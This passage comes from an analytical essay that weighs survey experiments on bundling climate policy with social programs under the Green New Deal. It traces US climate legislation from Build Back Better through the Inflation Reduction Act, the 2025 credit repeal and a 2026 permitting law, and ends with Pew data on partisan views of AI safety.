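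The estimate of zero also has a margin of error, so redistribution could have raised support by about 0.04, the equivalent of one person in eight moving up a step. A modest gain would be consistent with both studies.

The two experiments also tested different programs. Marshall and colleagues didn't test a job guarantee, affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or free college. Of their four redistribution policies, only union clean energy jobs and public health insurance resembled anything in the earlier experiment. They averaged the effects of all four, so a loss from monthly cash payments could have offset a gain from union jobs.

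They also left out costs and sponsors so that people would judge the content. But a respondent who reads about monthly cash payments to citizens without a stated cost may imagine an enormous one, or assume that Democrats are behind the plan. Bergquist and colleagues prevented such guesses by stating costs and sponsors, but the costs were often too low, and some policies had sponsors from both parties, which the Green New Deal never had. In a real campaign, opponents would give their own cost estimates, and people would soon know whose plan it was.

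The mix of respondents also matters, because a sample with more Democrats will show a larger overall effect if Democrats like a program and Republicans don't care about it. Marshall and colleagues recruited as many conservatives as liberals. In Bergquist and colleagues' party comparison, Democrats judged roughly 6,200 packages and Republicans judged roughly 3,900.

Finally, two years passed between the surveys. By August 2021 Biden was president and Democrats were trying to pass very large spending bills, so economic programs may have looked more partisan than before. Testing this would require running the same experiment in both years.

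The studies agree that broad economic programs didn't drive Republicans or conservatives away, but they differ on how much support such programs add. I expect a job guarantee to add less than 12 points to support for a real bill, because the bill would come with a realistic price and voters rarely have to choose between two climate bills.

 

### The name and the sponsors

Both experiments left out the words "Green New Deal." The Yale researcher Kathryn McConnell tested how including them affects support. Between February 28 and April 3, 2021, she surveyed 1,203 people in rural counties of 11 western states. One group rated a proposed policy that would "reduce greenhouse gases, create millions of jobs, and invest in infrastructure" on a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely supportive). Another group read the same description with the policy's name included.

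The name lowered support by 0.64 points on the seven-point scale. McConnell also gives this as 9.1 percentage points, which is 0.64 divided by seven, not the share of people who switched from support to opposition. Support fell by 0.93 points among Republicans, 0.56 among people who belonged to neither party, and 0.29 among Democrats, though the drop among Democrats could easily be chance.

The name "Green New Deal" slightly widened an existing partisan gap. Without the name, Democrats gave the policy an average of 6.2 and Republicans 3.2, a gap of 3 points. With it, the averages were 6.0 and 2.4, a gap of 3.6, so about five-sixths of the gap was present without the name. Some respondents may have guessed that a plan to cut greenhouse gases and create jobs came from Democrats, but many Republicans probably disliked the policy itself.

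McConnell interprets the name as a party cue, and the differences between parties fit that interpretation. But a name can also remind people of a plan's contents. The description left out the job guarantee and health care, and a Republican who recognized the Green New Deal could have lowered his rating because he remembered those provisions or the $93 trillion cost estimate. Her experiment measures the name's effect on support but doesn't show which of these associations caused it.

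She also tried adding a warning that climate change would reduce water for farmers, increase wildfire damage and bring more heat waves to the West. With the warning, the name still lowered support by 0.53 points, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. She advises that it may sometimes be better to discuss what is in the Green New Deal without naming it.

Fewer than 1% of the people she tried to reach completed the survey, so her respondents may be unusual. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair. But only about a third of the rural westerners surveyed were Democrats, and the average effect would probably be smaller in a population with more Democrats.

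Benegal and Green's experiment provides less evidence about party cues than the paper's title suggests. In March and April 2019, they showed 2,008 adults six climate policies. Democrats endorsed four of them and Republicans criticized those four, with the roles reversed for the other two. The researchers randomized each policy's cost but not its sponsors. Nobody saw a carbon tax endorsed by Democrats or a green job guarantee endorsed by Republicans, so a difference between the parties could come from the policy as well as from its endorsement.

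| Policy | Endorsed by | Support among Democrats | Support among Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green job guarantee | Democrats | 66% | 27% |
| Renewable or zero-carbon electricity by 2050 | Democrats | 69% | 31% |
| Climate adaptation fund | Democrats | 66% | 25% |
| Reforestation | Democrats | 74% | 44% |
| Carbon tax with dividends | Republicans | 39% | 53% |
| Carbon capture and nuclear research | Republicans | 39% | 59% |

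The table is still useful for comparing the four Democratic policies with one another. The job guarantee had a 39-point gap and the electricity requirement had a 38-point gap, so with the same party behind both, the social program divided people about as much as the energy policy did.

*Testing the relationship between political cueing and environmental opinion* reports an experiment that randomly varied the sponsors of new federal spending on environmental protection. Its 800 respondents were all Democrats or Republicans. Republican support was about 12% lower when the sponsors were Democrats than when they were Republicans or came from both parties. Democratic support didn't depend on the sponsors' party. The respondents were a convenience sample, but the result agrees with Bergquist and colleagues, who found that people preferred bipartisan sponsors to Democratic ones and that Republicans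 accounted for the entire preference.

That spending proposal included no job guarantee or health plan. Democratic sponsors would therefore have reduced Republican support for an energy-only Green New Deal as well. But a narrower plan might have attracted Republican sponsors, in which case narrowing the contents would have improved the party cue.

### When people notice the cost

Benegal and Green found that the stated cost of a policy had little effect on support for it. Support for the green job guarantee was 49% with no stated cost, 46% with a low one, 44% with a medium one and 48% with a high one. Of the five policies whose costs would fall on the government or taxpayers, only the adaptation fund clearly lost support, falling from 52% with no stated cost to about 41% at the medium and high levels. They saw reason to doubt that attacks on the cost of climate programs persuade many people.

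Bergquist and colleagues, by contrast, found that cost could reduce a package's chances by 21 points. The studies probably disagree mostly because people saw different kinds of cost. Few voters can tell whether a given number of billions is a lot for a national program, and Benegal and Green's respondents had no cheaper version to compare it with. An extra $55 on the monthly energy bill is easy to understand. This may be why Republican senators restated $93 trillion as $65,000 per family.

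Even in the conjoint experiment, where people could compare prices directly, the largest increase in government spending had less than half the effect of the largest increase in energy bills. A plan that pays for clean energy by taxing the wealthy or borrowing should therefore be easier to defend than one that raises household costs. This is an argument for public investment over a carbon price, whether or not the plan includes a job guarantee.

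In *Memo*, a polling report for Data for Progress, Ganz and McElwee gave respondents counterarguments, party framing and randomly varied costs at the same time. Eight of eleven Green New Deal policies still had more supporters than opponents among likely voters. Data for Progress wanted the plan to succeed, but this poll was a harder test than many of its others, which described the policies favorably. The poll tested the policies separately, so a voter could accept most of them and still reject a bill that included all eleven.

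### Arguments about race and class

Advocates can also bundle causes in their message without changing the policy itself. In 2021, the Yale political scientists Micah English and Joshua Kalla tested this by varying the argument for six policies that don't mention race. The policies were the Green New Deal, a $15 minimum wage, student debt forgiveness, looser housing rules, Medicare for All and marijuana reform, according to Slow Boring's *If you want to talk about racism, talk about racism*. One argument was about economic class, another was about racial justice, and a third combined the two, according to History News Network.

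The class argument raised support by 2.1 percentage points, according to a passage from the paper that Jabberwocking quotes. Neither the racial justice argument nor the combined one had a detectable effect. These figures average over all six policies, so they don't measure how well any argument worked for the Green New Deal in particular.

A gain of 2.1 points is small, which is another sign that a new message affects support less than a new policy does. Changing the stated goal of a solar and wind program also hardly affected support in Mildenberger's 2026 surveys. The policy stayed the same in both cases, so people who had already made up their minds about it had little reason to change their answers.

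English and Kalla's result may be compatible with the fall in support that Marshall and colleagues found for social justice. Arguing that a minimum wage would reduce racial inequality doesn't change the policy, while reserving a quarter of infrastructure contracts for certain businesses changes who gets the money. Conservatives could ignore the argument more easily than the rule, which may be why only the rule and the commissions lowered support. If so, the resolution's sponsors would risk less by stating equity goals in speeches than by writing specific preferences into a bill.

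### Packages with an unpopular part

Sometimes a climate policy needs an unpopular measure, and advocates can add popular ones to compensate. *The effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy* (Fesenfeld, 2022) tested whether this works, using 9,115 people in the United States and Germany. The policies were meant to reduce meat consumption or the use of fossil-fuel cars. They included taxes, limits on consumers (such as meat-free days in public cafeterias), stricter standards for producers, and government support for low-emission alternatives.

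All participants first judged these four measures one at a time. About 3,000 people then chose between packages that combined all four at different levels of strictness. This allowed a comparison of each measure's effect alone and in a package.

A high tax lowered a proposal's chances by 27 points among Americans when they judged the tax alone, but by 18 points when it was part of a package. In Germany the effect shrank from 15 points to 9. The method probably explains part of this drop. If two proposals differ in only one measure, people have to choose based on that measure, while in a package they also have three others to consider. Popular measures lost even more of their effect than taxes and restrictions did, so people seem to focus more on the parts that will burden them when a package is complicated.

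Compensation worked much better in Germany. Fesenfeld estimated that 59% of Germans would choose a package that combined a high fossil fuel tax with strong support for low-emission transport and strict standards for car makers, and that put no limits on driving into cities. Only 30% would choose the tax with no compensating measures.

Americans were harder to win over. In the United States, support for low-emission alternatives added about 8 points and strict producer standards added about 4.5. If these effects are additive, the two measures offset roughly 12 of the 18 points lost to a high tax. In Germany they add more than 23 points, which easily outweighs the tax. US advocates would therefore need to add more compensation or leave out the tax.

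Fesenfeld also found that people in both countries thought a package would restrict their lives slightly more than single measures would. Germans also considered packages more effective against climate change, but among Americans the difference was not statistically significant.

All four measures were climate policies, so this bundling was narrower than the Green New Deal's. We can't infer from the effects of a consumer subsidy how much a job guarantee would compensate for a carbon tax. But the finding about attention probably applies to the Green New Deal too, since there is no obvious reason for people to overlook a tax less often when the package also contains health care. Fesenfeld advises putting the benefits at the center of the message, because people will notice the costs anyway.

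### From survey answers to votes in Congress

A survey respondent can choose a package in a few seconds, and every choice counts equally, but Congress hears far more from some people than from others. Including unionized clean energy jobs raised a package's chances of being chosen by 10 points, yet the unions that represented energy workers opposed the Green New Deal. Their members are a tiny part of any national sample, but a senator from a coal state hears from their union. The health care campaign of 2009 had the same advantage of organization over the climate campaign.

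Experimenters also control what all their respondents read. Fesenfeld points out that in public debate, politicians, journalists and interest groups will pick out particular parts of a package and focus on those. Respondents who approve of a whole package in an experiment may therefore never see it presented whole again. Benegal and Green included one short criticism of each policy, but opponents of the Green New Deal had months of television coverage and a withdrawn fact sheet that mentioned cows.

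Bundling might also affect whether opponents campaign against a plan at all. Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023) observe that some earlier US climate measures attracted little public attention and that opponents made minimal efforts to politicize them. Adding a job guarantee would make a little-noticed bill much more visible. The guarantee could raise support by 12 points in an experiment and still reduce it in practice if it prompted opponents to start a national campaign they would not otherwise have run. This risk was smaller for a plan already as prominent as the Green New Deal.

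Marshall and colleagues note that Congress regularly combines policies even though doing so can reduce public support, and they suggest that the aim is often to win particular members' votes. A pipeline or tax credit that doesn't matter to the average voter might win over the one senator a bill needs. But adding a provision can also lose members' votes, even if it is popular nationally, because many legislators reject compromises for fear of punishment by their party's primary voters.

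Public opinion can also change after a law passes. Bergquist and colleagues acknowledge that the way a policy distributes costs and benefits may strengthen or weaken support for it. Their respondents were judging a job guarantee and energy costs that they had not yet experienced.

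## From Build Back Better to the repeal of clean energy credits, 2021–2026

In 2021 Democrats controlled the House and held 50 Senate seats, with Vice President Kamala Harris to break ties. They put President Biden's climate program into a much larger bill, the Build Back Better Act. The bill had no job guarantee, but it is the closest Congress has come to passing something like the Green New Deal.

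### What Build Back Better joined together

According to the House Budget Committee's *The Build Back Better Act* (2021), Democrats planned to spend $1.75 trillion, including more than $550 billion on climate. Over $300 billion of the climate money would go to tax credits to make clean power, electric vehicles and efficient homes cheaper. Another $29 billion would go into a fund for low-emission technology, with at least 40% of the investment in low-income and disadvantaged communities.

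More than two-thirds of the spending had little to do with emissions. The bill offered free preschool for three- and four-year-olds, four weeks of paid family and medical leave, cheaper child care and wider health coverage. It also extended monthly payments to nearly 40 million families with children. Supporters of bundling had this kind of benefit in mind, because parents would notice it within months.

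Some provisions were meant to win over particular legislators. Democrats from New York and New Jersey had demanded a larger deduction for state and local taxes, which mostly helps well-off homeowners. A budget watchdog's estimates, reprinted by Portside, put its cost at $275 billion, more than that of paid leave. The deduction kept their votes but helped lose the vote of Jared Golden of Maine, who objected to a tax break for the rich. He was the only Democrat to vote no when the House passed the bill 220 to 213 in November 2021, according to Foley & Lardner's *Top Ten*.

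### Why reconciliation favors large packages

No Republican senator was going to vote for the bill, so Democrats used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a tax and spending bill by simple majority after limited debate. Congress first adopts a budget that instructs its committees to change taxes and spending by certain amounts, then combines the committees' proposals into a single bill. It can usually pass only one such bill for each annual budget.

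A party with a narrow majority may therefore get one or two chances in two years to enact its program. Anyone whose proposal isn't in the bill may have to wait for years, so every group in the party has a reason to insist on being included. Democrats had one bill that could pass without Republicans, and supporters of child care and supporters of solar power both wanted their proposals in it. That was reason enough to combine the two, whatever Democrats believed about public opinion.

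Reconciliation also limits what a party can include in a bill. Under the Byrd Rule, senators can strike a provision if its effect on the budget is incidental to its purpose. In February 2021 the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, decided that a $15 minimum wage didn't qualify for another reconciliation bill. A binding limit on emissions would probably have failed the same test. Democrats could pay companies to act or tax them for not acting, but they couldn't easily order them to act. Much of the Green New Deal resolution consisted of rights and standards, which are hard to pass through reconciliation.

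Reconciliation encouraged Democrats to write a very large bill. But with only 50 senators, they couldn't lose a single vote, so any reluctant Democrat in the Senate could force cuts.

### What the Senate removed

That senator, Joe Manchin of West Virginia, had already forced Democrats to drop a plan to reward electric companies for switching to clean power and penalize those that didn't. In December 2021 he announced that he couldn't support the bill. Fortune (2021) reports that he accused the White House of "badgering" him but said he would consider a completely rewritten bill. The monthly payments to families stopped at the end of that year.

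According to KION, Senator Joe Manchin rejected any climate or tax measures in mid-July 2022. Within two weeks he reversed himself, and he and Chuck Schumer announced the Inflation Reduction Act, a much smaller bill than Build Back Better. The table compares the two bills, using figures from a House committee, a budget watchdog, Akin Gump's *Comprehensive Section-By-Section of the Inflation Reduction Act* (2022) and a New York Times article in the Las Vegas Sun (2022).

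| Part | House bill, November 2021 | Inflation Reduction Act, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate and energy | About $555 billion | $369 billion |
| Preschool and child care | $380 billion | Nothing |
| Paid leave | $205 billion | Nothing |
| Expanded child tax credit | $190 billion for one year | Nothing |
| Housing | $150 billion | Nothing |
| Care at home for older and disabled people | $150 billion | Nothing |
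| Health insurance | Lower premiums, wider Medicaid coverage, hearing care under Medicare | $64 billion for lower premiums |
| Drug prices | Medicare negotiates prices | Medicare negotiates prices |
| Taxes | 15% minimum tax on large corporations, surtaxes on very high incomes | A narrower 15% minimum tax |

Climate and energy made up about 31% of the spending in Build Back Better and 85% in the Inflation Reduction Act. Manchin cut climate spending by a third and removed almost everything else. The result was a climate law with some health care and tax provisions, much closer to the narrow approach than Build Back Better was.

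Manchin also got the law to require new oil and gas leases, and Democratic leaders separately promised him that they would help complete a gas pipeline in West Virginia and speed up energy permits. This fits Marshall and colleagues' suggestion that Congress often bundles policies to win particular members' votes, since helping the fossil fuel industry did more to win the fiftieth vote than preschool or paid leave did.

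The name "Inflation Reduction Act" also tied climate policy to an economic concern. Prices were rising at their fastest rate in about 40 years, and Manchin blamed government spending. The new bill would raise $739 billion, leaving roughly $300 billion to reduce deficits. Democrats therefore presented the largest climate investment in US history as a remedy for inflation.

The Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act on August 7, 2022, by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President Harris breaking the tie, and the House passed it on August 12 by 220 to 207. No Republican voted for it. Forecasters expected the law to cut emissions to about 40% below 2005 levels by 2030, short of the 50% Biden had pledged.

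### A labor rule inside a tax credit

Democrats couldn't raise the minimum wage through reconciliation, but they could attach a wage rule to a tax credit. A company that builds a large solar farm gets a basic credit worth 6% of its investment. To get 30%, it must pay construction workers at least the prevailing wage, which is roughly what the Labor Department finds typical for the trade and area. Apprentices from registered training programs must also do part of the work, 15% of the hours on projects begun since 2024.

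Suppose a solar farm costs $100 million. The credit is worth $6 million if the company doesn't meet the labor conditions and $30 million if it does. If construction wages would otherwise total $20 million and the rules raise them by 15%, the company spends an extra $3 million to gain $24 million, so almost any company would comply. The usual credit before the law was also 30%, so the rule works more as a penalty for companies that don't comply than as a bonus for those that do.

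The condition is much more closely tied to decarbonization than a job guarantee is. It applies to people who build clean energy projects, and it doesn't require a separate program or budget. It also addresses the energy unions' complaint that the resolution was vague about jobs.

Some evidence suggests that the wage rule changed the building trades unions' position. North America's Building Trades Unions was listed on the March 2019 letter criticizing the Green New Deal resolution. In June 2025, when the Senate was about to cut the clean energy credits, its president, Sean McGarvey, warned that the bill could be the biggest job-killing bill in the country's history. His members had by then spent almost three years working on projects that used the credits, so the jobs may have mattered as much as the wage rule. Still, specific benefits seem to have won union support that the resolution's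 broad labor clauses had not.

But when Congress ended the credits for new wind and solar farms, it also ended the incentive to pay prevailing wages on those projects.

### The "Green New Scam"

By 2024 Donald Trump was calling the Green New Deal the "Green New Scam," and he used both names for policies that Congress had passed. In a speech to the Economic Club of New York that September, he promised to terminate the Green New Deal and take back all unspent money from the Inflation Reduction Act.

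On his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, Trump signed an executive order with a section headed "Terminating the Green New Deal." It required agencies to pause payments under both the Inflation Reduction Act and the 2021 infrastructure law, which 19 Republican senators had voted for. In March he told Congress that he had ended the "Green New Scam." But the clean energy tax credits were still in force, because only Congress could repeal them.

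Conservatives such as Representative Chip Roy of Texas used the same phrase when demanding full repeal. In June, Trump wrote on social media that he hated green tax credits and called them largely a "giant SCAM." Three days after signing the repeal, he issued another order telling the Treasury to strictly enforce the end of the wind and solar credits. Its stated aim, which A&O Shearman quotes, was to "build upon and strengthen" what Congress had done.

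Democrats had left out the job guarantee, universal health care and the name, but Trump still attacked the result as a Green New Deal. Removing unpopular items from a package therefore doesn't stop opponents from campaigning against the original version. Voting for a law doesn't necessarily stop them either, since the same order also covered the infrastructure money.

### What Congress repealed and what it kept

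Republicans also used reconciliation for the repeal. Their One Big Beautiful Bill Act combined cuts to the energy credits with large tax cuts, reductions in Medicaid and more money for immigration enforcement. No Democrat in either chamber voted for it. The Senate passed it 51 to 50 on July 1, 2025, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie (Moczulewski, Abouhosah et al., 2025), and the House approved it two days later, 218 to 214 (Cravath, Swaine & Moore).

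The next table summarizes the main changes described in the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) and in the agency's second paper on the subject. The budget estimates come from Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation and cover slightly different periods, mostly 2026 to 2033 or 2034.

| Credit | Position after July 2025 | Effect on the federal budget |
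|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles (new, used and commercial) | Ended September 30, 2025 | Saves $189.7 billion |
| Rooftop solar and similar home equipment | Ended December 31, 2025 | Saves $77.4 billion |
| Home efficiency improvements | Ended December 31, 2025 | Saves $21.2 billion |
| Efficient new homes | Ended June 30, 2026 | Saves $5.4 billion |
| Vehicle chargers | Ended June 30, 2026 | Saves $2.0 billion |
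| New wind and solar plants | Must start construction before July 5, 2026, or produce power before 2028 | Saves $152.2 billion, with other changes to the clean electricity credits |
| Clean hydrogen | Must start construction before 2028, five years earlier than before | Saves $5.9 billion |
| Manufacturing of clean energy parts | Ends sooner for wind parts and critical minerals, now covers coal for steelmaking | Saves $48.8 billion |
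| New nuclear, geothermal and other zero-emission plants | Full credit if construction starts before 2033 | Part of the clean electricity figure |
| Existing nuclear plants | Continues | None |
| Carbon capture | Continues, with more for captured carbon that companies reuse | Costs $10.9 billion |
| Clean fuels | Continues to 2029 instead of 2027 | Costs $25.7 billion, with a biodiesel credit |

Most of the surviving credits also came with new limits on using Chinese and other foreign suppliers. Wind and solar projects that had started construction before 2025 could still claim the older credits, so the government will keep subsidizing some of them for years.

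Republicans evidently cared about what was in the law, not only about who had passed it. Democrats had created the solar and nuclear credits in the same law, but Republicans repealed the solar credit and kept the one for existing nuclear plants, even though ending it would have saved about $25 billion, according to a 2023 estimate. They also increased spending on carbon capture and biofuels. Senator John Barrasso and his colleagues had been recommending nuclear power and carbon capture since the fight over the resolution in 2019, and farm states had long wanted help for biofuels.

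Cost probably explains part of the pattern too. Republicans needed savings to offset their tax cuts, and vehicles, wind and solar offered the most.

### The Republicans who asked to keep the credits

Companies had announced billions of dollars in clean energy investments in Republican districts, and supporters of the law hoped this would protect it. Twenty-one House Republicans (2025) wrote to Jason Smith, the chairman of the tax-writing committee, on March 9, 2025. They warned that ending credits too early would raise electricity bills and jeopardize planned projects, and they asked for changes in "a targeted and pragmatic fashion." In 2024, 18 House Republicans had publicly opposed full repeal, according to Utility Dive.

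Their organizer, Andrew Garbarino of New York, sounded ready to block the bill. He told reporters that more than 20 members were saying, "Don't just think you can repeal these things and have our support" (E&E News, *More Republicans sign on to protect IRA credits*). A dozen members sent another letter supporting the credits on May 8 (Reuters, *Republican US lawmakers voice support for IRA energy tax credits*, 2025). After the committee approved an aggressive phaseout, 13 asked for gentler terms (S&P Global, *Thirteen US House Republicans seek 'thoughtful' phaseout to clean energy tax credits*, 2025).

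On May 22, the House passed an even harsher version. Twenty of the 21 signers voted for it, and Garbarino missed the vote because he had fallen asleep. On July 3, all 21 voted for the final bill. The only Republicans who voted against it were Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, neither of whom had signed the March letter. If two of the signers had switched their votes, the bill would have failed in a 216–216 tie.

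The letters had some effect. The House version had given developers of wind and solar farms only 60 days to start construction, and the final law allowed a year. Senators such as Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Chuck Grassley of Iowa had also wanted softer terms.

But the repeal was also bundled with other measures, so a member who wanted to save a battery factory would have had to vote against tax cuts, border spending and the president's main legislative goal. In a separate vote on the energy credits, some of the 21 might well have kept their word. The same kind of pressure had helped supporters of the credits in 2022, when a Democrat who disliked the new oil leases had to accept them to get the climate money.

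### Laws that passed with both parties

Congress also passed energy laws with votes from both parties. The Energy Act of 2020 authorized about $35 billion for research and demonstration projects in areas such as energy storage, advanced nuclear power and carbon capture, though Congress still had to appropriate the money separately. Trump signed the act that December as part of a bill that also funded the government and provided pandemic relief. The same bill ordered an 85% cut over 15 years in hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Manufacturers that had developed substitutes supported the cut.

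The ADVANCE Act of 2024 was narrower. Congress lowered the fees companies pay for federal review of advanced reactor designs and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to work faster. The act passed the House 393–13 and the Senate 88–2, again attached to an unrelated bill, on firefighting grants. Ed Markey, the Green New Deal's Senate sponsor, was one of the two senators who voted against it.

These laws count in favor of narrow policies, but neither passed alone. Supporters from both parties first agreed on the energy measures, then attached them to legislation Congress had to pass or wanted to pass. This kind of bundling doesn't need to attract supporters to climate policy, as long as it gives no one a reason to remove the energy measures.

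In *Advancing bipartisan decarbonization policies*, Renae Marshall and Matthew Burgess (2022) studied state bills from 2015 to 2020. Bills with sponsors from both parties tended to give people and businesses more choices, for example by helping to finance renewable energy. Bills that restricted choices, for example by limiting emissions, more often depended on Democrats alone. Sponsors may have found Republican partners for bills that required less of people and businesses, so the comparison can't show how a particular bill would have done without its mandates or social programs. It does suggest that keeping a bill narrow wasn't enough to win Republican support, since Republicans often opposed mandates, which are narrow policies.

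Apart from the rule on hydrofluorocarbons, the bipartisan measures also did much less to cut emissions than the Inflation Reduction Act. That law's headline sum was more than ten times the Energy Act's, and most of it was in tax credits that companies could claim without waiting for Congress to fund them each year.

### Whether one party's law could last

Supporters of the broad approach can argue that it made the Inflation Reduction Act possible. The campaign for a Green New Deal pushed climate up the Democratic agenda, and progressives agreed to support a $369 billion law after asking for trillions. Including health care probably helped too, because when Manchin turned against the climate measures in July 2022, Democrats still had a bill on drug prices and insurance subsidies, and they could add the climate money back to it. Medicare's savings on drugs then helped pay for the package.

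This is a good argument for having a coalition, but a weaker one for including the social programs in Build Back Better. Nearly all of them failed before the final vote, and Manchin's objections to their cost helped delay the climate program by more than half a year. Nobody knows whether he would have accepted a climate-only bill in 2021, since he represented a coal state and also disliked some of the climate measures.

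Critics can point out that a law passed without Republican votes lost much of its climate spending within three years, as soon as Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency. Egan and Mullin had warned of this, but one-party laws sometimes survive. No Republican voted for the final version of the Affordable Care Act in 2010, and in 2017 a Republican-controlled Senate voted 51 to 49 against repealing much of it. By then about 20 million people had gained health insurance.

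Far fewer people had received a benefit they could recognize from the Inflation Reduction Act's climate provisions. In 2023 about 516,000 people claimed the credits for new and used electric vehicles, roughly one adult in 500. Many of the other benefits went to companies, and a new factory can take years to open. The credits had not created a growing group of defenders. *New poll finds waning Democratic, independent support for green energy* (In Business Madison) describes an AP-NORC poll in which support for tax credits for electric vehicles and solar panels had weakened, mainly because Democrats and independents had become less enthusiastic.

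Josh Freed of Third Way blamed climate groups, which he said "wouldn't or couldn't sell the IRA," according to Axios' *Democrats retreat on the Green New Deal*. In Grist's *The Green New Deal has evolved. Now it's all about 'affordability.'*, progressive policy writers blame the law itself, arguing that it didn't deliver tangible results to working-class voters quickly enough. Their explanation fits the numbers better, since people who couldn't afford a car didn't benefit from a credit for buying one, however well it was advertised.

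The programs that Manchin removed would have reached many more people, but they might not have protected the clean energy credits. In the fall of 2025, Democrats blocked government funding for 43 days to try to extend the health insurance subsidies, which did reach millions. Republicans let the subsidies expire anyway. Even if Republicans had given in, they could have extended the subsidies without restoring the clean energy credits. Once a package is law, Congress can repeal it piece by piece, and people who defend one piece don't have to defend the others.

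### From the Green New Deal to affordability

By the summer of 2025, Democrats had almost stopped using the name "Green New Deal." Axios reports that over three months, Democrats in Congress mentioned it six times on social media and the floor, while Republicans mentioned it 337 times. Markey and Ocasio-Cortez had not reintroduced their resolution. The Sunrise Movement raised less than $30,000 in the first half of the year.

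Some Democrats still supported the policies. In March 2026, 122 House Democrats proposed an "Energy Bills Relief Act" that would restore the lost credits and protect households from the cost of supplying power to data centers, according to SEEC's *House Democrats Want Clean Energy Tax Credits Back* (2026). They made up more than half of the party's House members, while fewer than half had supported the 2019 resolution.

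A month later the Climate and Community Institute, a left-leaning think tank, published an agenda it called "green economic populism." It included caps on home insurance rates, a ban on utility shutoffs, free public transit and a moratorium on data centers. This is still bundling, but the benefit to households comes first and the cut in emissions is almost a side effect. It also has a weakness that the Green New Deal didn't have, because a voter who cares mainly about bills will support natural gas when it is cheaper than clean power. Third Way's December 2025 poll, in which most voters wanted a mix of energy sources, is consistent with this.

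Affordability became the Democrats' main message for the midterm elections, as the Los Angeles Times' *A new piece of Democrats' midterm strategy* (2026) reported in July. The war with Iran had pushed up fuel prices, and electricity bills were rising too. The New Republic's *Climate Change Is on the Ballot* gives the example of Hannah Pingree, the Democratic candidate for governor of Maine. In a debate, she recommended heat pumps and better insulation to save money and reduce dependence on foreign oil, without mentioning climate change.

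Republicans kept using the name "Green New Deal." In Michigan's Senate race, Mike Rogers warned that Abdul El-Sayed would bring "another Green New Deal." Grist's *Climate progressives won the midterms without saying 'climate'* reports that El-Sayed had once published a strong defense of the plan but didn't mention it in their hour at the Detroit Economic Club. El-Sayed won easily. Will Lawrence, a cofounder of the Sunrise Movement, won a House seat in Michigan. Two new representatives from New York City, Claire Valdez and Darializa Avila Chevalier, did campaign on the Green New Deal by name.

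On November 3 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The Climate and Community Institute counted 56 congressional candidates who fit its idea of green economic populism, and 39 of them won, according to Truthout's *"Green Economic Populism" Candidates Won 39 Out of 56 Races for Congress*. This is weak evidence that the message helped them win, because virtually all of the candidates were Democrats in a very good year for Democrats, some held safe seats, and the institute was judging its own strategy. A better test would compare them with similar Democrats in similar districts who talked about prices but not about energy.

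Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes the Democratic victory to high prices, the Iran war and worries about corruption. The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) shows that at least four signers of the March 2025 letter lost their seats: Juan Ciscomani, Gabe Evans, Thomas Kean and Ryan Mackenzie. Many Republicans who had never defended the credits also lost. Trump has promised to veto Democratic legislation, so the new majority is unlikely to restore the credits before he leaves office in January 2029.

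### The permitting law of December 2026

In its last two months, the outgoing Congress passed a large energy law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, with votes from both parties. The law speeds up federal approval of power lines, pipelines, mines and power plants, and limits lawsuits against them. It also makes data centers pay for the new generation and transmission they need. The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). The House passed it 249–176 on December 1, according to WBJB's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026), and Trump signed it two days later.

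Almost all Republicans supported the permitting reform bill, along with 15 Democratic senators and 46 House Democrats, according to WSOC-TV's *Energy developers, lawmakers find common ground on permitting changes*. Labor unions, clean energy companies and fossil fuel companies also supported it, while many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Sheldon Whitehouse, the Democrat who had challenged Barrasso over carbon capture in 2019, helped write the bill.

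The law, at nearly 500 pages, is also a bundle, but a different kind from the Green New Deal. Christy Goldfuss of the Natural Resources Defense Council, which opposed it, told WBJB that about a quarter of the bill addressed goals both sides shared, such as faster transmission lines. The rest, she said, rewrote basic environmental laws. A similar trade in Marshall and colleagues' experiment lost liberals without gaining conservatives. In Congress the trade also split the left, but it won Republican votes because the companies and unions behind those projects wanted the permits.

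The sponsors didn't have to agree on which projects the country should build. Hannah Safford of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, called the bill "agnostic about what gets built" and thought this had helped it pass. Wind, solar and batteries account for most new US power capacity, so Whitehouse and the clean energy industry expect clean energy projects to benefit most. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon voted against the bill because the Trump administration had spent two years blocking such projects and he didn't trust it to approve them now.

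## Where the parties and the public stand on AI safety, 2023–2026

Americans had been dividing by party over climate change for two decades when the Green New Deal resolution appeared. They have had much less time to divide over AI safety policy. The term here means rules to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as those that require testing, audits or incident reporting, or that limit the pace of development. Democrats and Republicans are still much closer on AI safety than on climate, but they are moving apart quickly.

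Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) describes the newest survey, of 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026. The party figures below come from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026), which counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

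| Year | Democrats more concerned than excited | Republicans more concerned than excited | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | −9 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | +7 |

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Between 2023 and 2026, the gap shifted 20 points toward greater Democratic concern, or almost 7 points a year. The partisan gap in worrying "a great deal" about climate change grew by only about 2 points a year before reaching 49 points in 2017. If the AI gap kept moving at its recent rate, it would match the 2017 climate gap by late 2032. However, three years of data can't support much of a forecast, and Republican concern about AI has hardly changed since 2025.

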